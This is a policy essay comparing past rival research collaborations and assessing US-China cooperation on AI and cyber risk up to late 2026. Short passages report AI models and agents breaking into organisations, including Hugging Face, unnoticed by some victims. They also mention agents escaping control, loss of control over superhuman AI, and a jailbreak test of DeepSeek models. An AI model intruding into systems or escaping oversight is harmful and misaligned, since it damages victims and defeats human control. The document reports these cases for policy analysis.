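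Some of the members' saving could have come from weaker competition rather than from cutting out duplication. In the model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, firms that plan their research together do less of it when little knowledge leaks out, and Irwin and Klenow say in *Sematech* (1996) that most knowledge about producing chips stays inside the firm that gains it. But the members remained free to do their own research, and most of their research stayed outside SEMATECH.

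It is also unclear how much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery of American chipmakers. The dollar fell at about the same time, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year, but a company's own estimate is weak evidence.

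The members' later decisions are more convincing evidence. When government funding ended in 1996, the members increased their own contributions. SEMATECH had also excluded foreign companies at first, and turned away the Japanese firm NEC in 1988. But in 1995 it began working with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and by the early 2000s five of its 13 members were foreign. Preparing factories for the new wafers was very expensive, so the chipmakers had more to gain from sharing the cost than from keeping foreign competitors out.

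### The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the Clean Energy Research Center, or CERC, in November 2009. Its researchers worked on cleaner coal, electric vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. CERC had a planned five-year budget of $150 million, split equally between the two countries. Companies and other partners were to provide half of the money. Each government paid only its own researchers.

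American companies feared that Chinese partners would copy their technology, so each of the three research groups had to agree on an intellectual-property plan before starting work. Under these plans, participants kept the rights to technology they brought with them, and had to negotiate in good faith to give partners in the other country non-exclusive licences to joint inventions. Two Chinese government bodies backed the coal group's plan, the Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan*.

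The plans worked reasonably well as legal documents. *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that 8 of the 12 organisations asked had found the plan helpful. One American participant used it to resist a Chinese company's demand for an exclusive licence. *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014) also found that the plan had eased many participants' worries, although few had tested whether they could enforce it.

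But companies still shared little under the plans. Americans shared technology they already owned with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Several companies told GAO that they considered it risky to share such technology with any potential competitor. Three also had concerns about China, such as whether its courts would protect their rights.

By the end of 2015 the centre had supported about 1,100 researchers and produced 26 patent applications and 15 commercial products, including building software and a sealant that reduces heat loss. GAO couldn't judge whether this was a good result because CERC had set no targets. Lewis found that very little of the new intellectual property had come from Americans and Chinese working together. The centre drafted its first joint agreement on intellectual property in 2017, six years after research began, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC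 BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017). The agreement covered a free online tool for checking how much energy a building wastes, so its owners had little to protect.

Much of the useful exchange involved data. Engineers test how long a battery lasts by charging and discharging it repeatedly, which can take months or years. American and Chinese organisations agreed to pool some of their test results, saving months of work. In another project, researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that it could cost much less than expected. Such data are expensive to produce, but a competitor can't learn from them how to make a better battery or power plant. AI developers might similarly save effort by sharing the results of slow, expensive safety tests, although those could reveal how capable a new model is.

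Both governments were already spending heavily on clean energy, and companies would probably have developed many of the 15 products without CERC. The shared data are a clearer gain, because Americans otherwise had no comparable access to Chinese power plants. The second five-year phase was meant to bring more technology to market. One of the centre's legal advisers told GAO that this would increase the risk for companies, because they have invested more in a technology by the time it is close to market. The second phase was due to end in 2020, and there was no third phase.

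### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France meant to produce energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985. The United States left the project in the late 1990s over its cost and rejoined in 2003. The present members, who signed the construction agreement in 2006, are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

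Fusion scientists had known each other for decades before the ITER project began. Governments declassified most research on magnetic fusion in 1958. When Soviet physicists reported remarkably high temperatures in their tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed the measurement. Laboratories around the world then adopted the design, which ITER also uses.

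The European Union pays about 45% of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members pay about 9% each. Every member, whatever its share, may use all the inventions made for ITER in its own publicly funded fusion research. Members keep the rights to what they already knew, and their manufacturers don't have to reveal everything about how they make the parts.

Members mostly contribute components rather than money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a reactor. This makes the expense easier to justify at home, but companies on different continents must then make parts that fit together to within millimetres. For years the central organisation had little authority over the national agencies that bought these parts. An outside review in 2013 severely criticised the management. In 2022 engineers found misshapen joints in sections of the reactor vessel and corrosion in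 cooling pipes, and had to repair parts already delivered.

In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion building the machine and to start it in 2016. Common estimates of the cost now exceed €20 billion. A new schedule in 2024 put the start of research in 2034 and the first experiments with the full fuel mixture in 2039. New technology of this size often costs more than planned, so the partnership isn't responsible for the whole overrun. But a single owner could have put one supplier in charge of all the vessel sections.

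Without ITER, some members might have built smaller reactors of their own, but no government seemed willing to pay for one this large alone. Private companies with newer magnets hope to get more energy out of fusion than they put in, and to do so before ITER. If one succeeds, ITER will still have trained engineers and developed parts, but it will have lost its main purpose.

ITER has survived serious political conflict. Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine in 2022, and that November it shipped a large magnet to France. Each member makes parts that the others need, so expelling Russia would have meant finding another manufacturer and delaying the project further.

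### Which conditions do the successes share?

The table compares six conditions that might help rivals do research together. It also includes the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which trained specialists but collapsed after the espionage accusations. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Harm neither side can avoid alone | Little competitive value | Prior personal contact | Agreed ownership rules | Results each side can check | Political protection | Outcome |
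|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | Partly | Yes | Yes, from 1956 | None needed | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Some | None needed | Yes | Yes | Success |
| SEMATECH | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probable success |
| CERC | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Partly | Yes, at first | Useful data, few joint inventions |
| ITER | No | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Unfinished |
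| US-China nuclear laboratories | Partly | Yes, for guarding material | Yes | Little needed | Partly | Lost in 1999 | Useful training, then collapse |

All three successes produced results that each side could check for itself, whereas the other three have done so only partly or not yet. A doctor could count polio cases, and an Intel engineer could try a new machine in Intel's own factory. If people can see early whether a project is working, its supporters can defend it if it is, and its managers can change course if it isn't, as SEMATECH's did. But a project's troubles may also cause its lack of results, as with ITER, which has none to check because it is late.

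Every successful programme had political protection, and the nuclear exchanges collapsed without it. Protection isn't sufficient, because presidents launched CERC and a treaty supports ITER, yet neither is among the successes. The kind of protection may matter too, since Chumakov needed one powerful patron for a few years, while a project that takes decades has to survive changes of government in every member country.

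A shared danger seems to matter less to cooperation than one might expect. Neither the United States nor China can avoid climate change alone, yet companies in CERC kept their best technology to themselves. Sharing it carried a commercial risk for them, while the benefit to the climate would have gone to everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on polio even though either could have protected its own children with Salk's vaccine.

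Having ownership rules doesn't distinguish the successes from the disappointments either. CERC had carefully drafted rules and Sabin had none. Rules probably help only when the results are valuable enough to argue over but not so valuable that companies refuse to share them. SEMATECH's results met both conditions, because its members all needed better equipment and competed mainly on what they made with it.

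The low competitive value of the results helps explain why the vaccine work was easier than CERC's, but it can't explain ITER's delay. Personal contact helped in several cases, though Sabin and Chumakov built a working relationship within about two years. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and someone who rated the cases differently could reach another conclusion.

### The cases nobody records

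Any list of well-known programmes will make joint research look more successful than it is, because successful programmes leave histories and former participants who want to tell the story, while a proposal that fails at the first meeting may leave only a few letters. Such a list will also make the features the successes shared look more important than they are. Some of the failed proposals may also have had political support and results that would have been easy to check.

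One publicly documented failure in the chip industry was U.S. Memories, a joint venture to manufacture memory chips. Seven American companies, most of them SEMATECH members, announced it in 1989. It collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest. Memory prices had fallen, so they could buy chips cheaply elsewhere. Distrust is unlikely to have been the main problem, since some of the same companies were successfully doing research together at the time.

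Successful joint research also doesn't necessarily improve relations between rivals. The Soviet and American work on polio didn't prevent the Berlin crisis of 1961 or the Cuban missile crisis a year later, although Hotez writes that cooperation between the two countries has improved foreign relations as well as science. Relations might have been worse without the polio work, but the few virologists involved could hardly have had much influence on either crisis.

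CERC may have done better as diplomacy than as joint research. Its managers credited it with contributing to seven major diplomatic outcomes, and it was operating when the two presidents jointly announced their climate targets in November 2014. But the two countries were cooperating unusually closely on climate policy at the time, so CERC may have resulted from good relations more than it caused them.

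## What has cooperation on AI and cyber risk between rivals achieved so far?

American and Chinese officials have been negotiating over hacking for more than a decade and over AI since 2024. They have issued several statements, and for a few years they exchanged some information about cybercrime. In September 2026 they announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents but did not explain how it would work. Scientists and international bodies have done most of the joint technical work. The table lists what each effort has publicly produced.

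| Channel | Statements | Exchange of information | Joint research or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agreement, 2015 | Ban on hacking for commercial gain | Requests for help with cybercrime cases | A joint exercise in 2016, no research |
| Government talks on AI, 2024–2026 | Human control over nuclear weapons; plan for an incident channel | Views on risks | None known |
| International AI Safety Report | Shared account of the evidence | Published findings only | Joint review of existing research |
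| Network of government AI institutes | Shared aims for testing | Among members, without China | Joint tests, without China |
| Cyber-response teams | Few | Notices of attacks | Regional drills, without the United States |
| Expert dialogues | "Red lines" and research priorities | Views, often in private | A few joint reports |

### The cyber agreement of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage, so it didn't forbid thefts like the one the American government had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers whom officials linked to China took the background checks of more than 21 million people.

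The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and they set up a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty. In April 2016 their officials practised responding together to simulated cyberattacks. They also planned to exchange samples of malicious software. Little is public about how much information they shared, but these arrangements were more practical than any the talks on AI have yet produced.

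Some evidence suggests that China at first kept its promise, at least in part. The American security company FireEye followed 72 groups of hackers that it believed were working from China. It saw them break into dozens of networks a month in 2013, but fewer than ten a month by the spring of 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's explanations included American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

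CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing commercial secrets over many years in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The agreement probably contributed to a temporary lull, but other causes explain at least some of it.

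Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It depended on what a hacker's government intended to do with the stolen secrets, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. A stolen jet engine design, for example, is useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer.

Outsiders could at least gather evidence on compliance, because private security firms investigate break-ins at their customers and publish their findings. A promise to report AI incidents would be harder to check, because victims may not notice them, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026.

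### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

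In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, but China had not publicly made the commitment before.

The two leaders did not define human control. A president might give the order personally but rely on an AI system's warning that enemy missiles were coming. Human control would protect against a false warning only if the president had the time and information to doubt it. The statement also included no way to verify compliance. It is hard to imagine either military accepting one, because each side's inspectors would have to examine how the other commands its nuclear forces.

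### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Official talks resumed under Donald Trump. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round on AI safety, but two months later the governments had announced few details, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Both men are close to their presidents and meet often, so this dialogue is less likely to be forgotten than the one in Geneva. But because it is tied to trade negotiations,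 disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt it.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published accounts of their agreements. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue about risks and benefits that would meet again in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House described much the same results. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

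The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table compares the accounts each side gave of both summits.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; the leaders agreed to use that term | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Incidents | A direct channel for warnings about serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
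| Testing | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices before release | Exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| Military AI | Humans always involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |
| Rules | Trump said the two would set "joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

The American accounts are more specific than the Chinese one on everything except the name, but they are mostly oral. The account of an understanding on military AI comes from an interview Bessent gave the day after the summit, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, which could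 apply to civilian as well as military AI.

Even Bessent's version is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying, in a single sentence, that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

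Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November without saying what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no contradiction, because two governments could agree on rules without giving authority to an international body. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation, CNA reports.

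UDN reported that the next session of the dialogue would be on 27 November. A search of news coverage up to 3 December found no account of it, so it is unclear whether the officials met. They may have met without announcing it, or postponed the session until closer to the next summit, which HK01 expects in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### The incident channel and the exchange of testing practice

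The September announcements did not define "incident" or specify who would answer a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Different officials would handle each of these. A central bank, for example, could respond to a crash but could do little about a stolen model.

In September, Bessent hoped to discuss protocols for AI agents that escape control and for non-state groups that use AI, especially for cyberattacks, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*. These subjects are much easier to discuss than AI-assisted attacks by a government's own hackers, because neither government has to admit wrongdoing.

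A hotline doesn't ensure that the other side will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive incident. The risk is greatest when a government suspects that a supposed accident was an attack, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

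Talks on military communication suggest that working out the details may be slow. The two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, and their officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communication in Washington in early November. Yet work on the memorandum was slow that month, partly because American officials disagreed with each other, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The officials responsible for AI incidents have very little of the experience with such agreements that military officers have built up over decades.

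There is less to report on testing. Bessent predicted an exchange of best practices in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but none of the accounts of Shenzhen reports that one took place. Such an exchange could range from handing over public guidelines to explaining how testers get a model to reveal a dangerous ability. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would produce a clearer result, because each government could compare the other's published rules with its own.

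### Chip controls on the day of the summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Companies now need a licence to rent out computing power from these chips to Chinese customers. Shipments of the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. CNA reports that the rules on shipments took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Shenzhen.

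The rules could matter a great deal. HK01 cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips will still provide about 65% of China's AI computing at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that rented abroad. If the estimate is right, American chips rented abroad will provide almost a third of China's AI computing.

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. A few days earlier, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while restricting exports. Bessent sees no contradiction. He told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He also said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition.

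Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If he is right, the chip controls may make Washington more willing to talk but Beijing less willing to disclose anything. An honest Chinese incident report could reveal how many chips a laboratory had and where it rented them, which American officials could use to tighten the controls. The United States could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export rules, but Chinese officials could not check that it kept the promise.

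### International bodies

China and the United States have signed several general statements together. In November 2023 they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in issuing the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 each co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI that the other had proposed.

The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The American and Chinese governments both named experts to the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report gives officials in both countries the same summary of the evidence, which helps when they are trying to agree on which risks to worry about. But its writers rely largely on published research, so it can't make up for findings that companies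 or governments withhold. The American government declined to back the 2026 edition, though the report didn't need its approval and American scientists still contributed.

In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI that includes Americans and Chinese. 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American and Chinese scientists can therefore assess research together even when the US government objects, although they have no special access to either government's tests.

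A smaller group works together on testing AI. In November 2024 a network to develop common methods was formed by the government AI institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. They later dropped "safety" from the network's name. China was not a founder, and in February 2025 it set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which connects existing universities, laboratories and state institutes.

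Members of the network have done technical work together. In one exercise, institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. One of the languages was Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. Chinese testers could have helped judge the answers without learning any company's secrets, because the models were public. It makes more sense for the network to exclude China from tests of unreleased models or of whether models can help with weapons.

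### Cyber-response teams

Most countries have a national team that warns organisations about attacks and asks foreign teams to shut down the computers involved. The American and Chinese teams both belong to FIRST, a worldwide association through which such teams find each other and exchange warnings. If an attacker in a third country uses computers in Shanghai to attack a bank in Chicago, both teams have a reason to stop the attack.

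Politics has also disrupted contact through FIRST. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2024 China's national team publicly accused American intelligence of breaking into Chinese technology organisations. A team that makes such accusations can still pass on routine warnings, but its foreign counterparts will be careful about what they send it.

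Teams from China and Taiwan have both taken part in a yearly cybersecurity drill in Asia, along with teams from Japan and Australia, so teams from hostile governments can practise technical procedures together. The United States is not a member of the group that organises the drill.

American and Chinese experts have also done a little joint research on network security. In 2011 a group brought together by the EastWest Institute in New York and the Internet Society of China published 46 recommendations for reducing spam, which harmed both countries and gave neither an advantage. The group hoped this work would lead to cooperation on harder subjects, but two years later the governments were publicly accusing each other of hacking.

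### Talks between experts

Unofficial Track II dialogues have grown quickly. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, which counted 12 such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries.

The best-known talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists have met since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help unqualified people build weapons of mass destruction. Later that year in Venice, they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

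The 2026 incident channel resembles what the scientists asked for in Venice, but their request may not have led to it. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months before the September summit, and that break-in could have prompted the channel instead. Expert talks may still have helped by giving officials ideas to use once they saw a need to act.

Other, less visible dialogues help prepare for cooperation. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic secretly met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, according to the *Financial Times*. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have compared how Americans and Chinese understand common AI terms. This work is necessary because people can use the same word with different aims. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", as he did in July 2026, Kimmel warns that he may mean protecting China's own technology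 and security from foreign threats as well as protecting users.

The Singapore Consensus, from a similar meeting of experts, goes further towards research but doesn't assign or fund the work.

### Has anyone run a joint test?

There is no known public record of American and Chinese government bodies testing an AI model together. The closest case is an exercise that Singapore's media regulator organised in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. Participants from nine Asian countries, including China, tried to make four models produce stereotypes in English and in their own languages. Two of the models came from the American companies Anthropic and Meta.

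The exercise shows that a neutral country can bring Chinese testers and American models together. But it tested for cultural bias, which reveals no secrets, so we can't tell from it whether the two sides would accept a similar arrangement for testing models' ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

More often, one side tests the other's models without asking. In September 2025 the American government's AI institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek could use the result to improve its safeguards. But the institute published it alongside an assessment of Chinese propaganda and a warning against relying on Chinese AI, so readers in Beijing had reason to see it as part of the competition. Warning DeepSeek privately beforehand might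 have made a fix more likely.

### What should the two countries attempt next?

American negotiators who have dealt with China tend to favour small first steps. Kimmel asked former officials from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, and a second group of experts involved in Track II talks, to rate 12 possible subjects for their value and chance of progress. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II experts were more hopeful about almost every subject.

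The former officials have seen more talks fail, including the climate and military dialogues that China suspended after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The Track II experts know more about AI and may see possibilities that a negotiator would miss. But they work with Chinese colleagues who have chosen to cooperate, which may make them too optimistic. Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and both governments want to prevent them.

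Others think small steps would not reduce the main danger. Plan A, a proposal Kimmel describes, would have the United States and China declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a stricter draft treaty in 2025. They argue that whoever builds an AI much more capable than people could lose control of it, with disastrous results worldwide, and that neither country will stop while the other continues. Inspectors could count advanced chips more easily than judge a laboratory's intentions, because the chips come from a few factories and run in large data centres.

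This argument is strong if the danger is as great and as near as its supporters believe, because an incident hotline can't stop a race. But a treaty would need the kind of inspections that China has resisted in other fields. Kimmel points out that China appears to be building up its nuclear arsenal towards parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. China may treat AI the same way.

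American sceptics worry that the United States will lose its lead because of talks. Some add that China gains just by prolonging negotiations, because the United States may delay new restrictions while talks continue. Washington issued the chip rules of 16 November three days before a summit, which is evidence against this claim. But CNA also reports that Trump had put off tougher limits and said he didn't want to insult China just before arriving.

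Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that the United States wants to use AI safety to contain China. A pause in AI development would leave the United States ahead, and a limit on computing power would resemble the export controls China already opposes. Some American arguments for dialogue add to this suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former export control officer at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks help the United States see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was trying to persuade Americans that talks serve their security, but a Chinese official who read her remarks could reasonably decide to say less.

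Fixing open-source software avoids several of these objections. Companies in both countries use the same free components, as the Log4j flaw showed, and a repair gives neither side a better AI model. China's 2021 reporting rules would still be a legal obstacle. American participants would fear that anything they shared with a Chinese partner would reach Chinese intelligence, and the Chinese partner might break the law by sharing unpublished flaws in return. The two sides could get round this by agreeing only on which programs each would check, then searching separately and sending each flaw straight to the software's maintainers.
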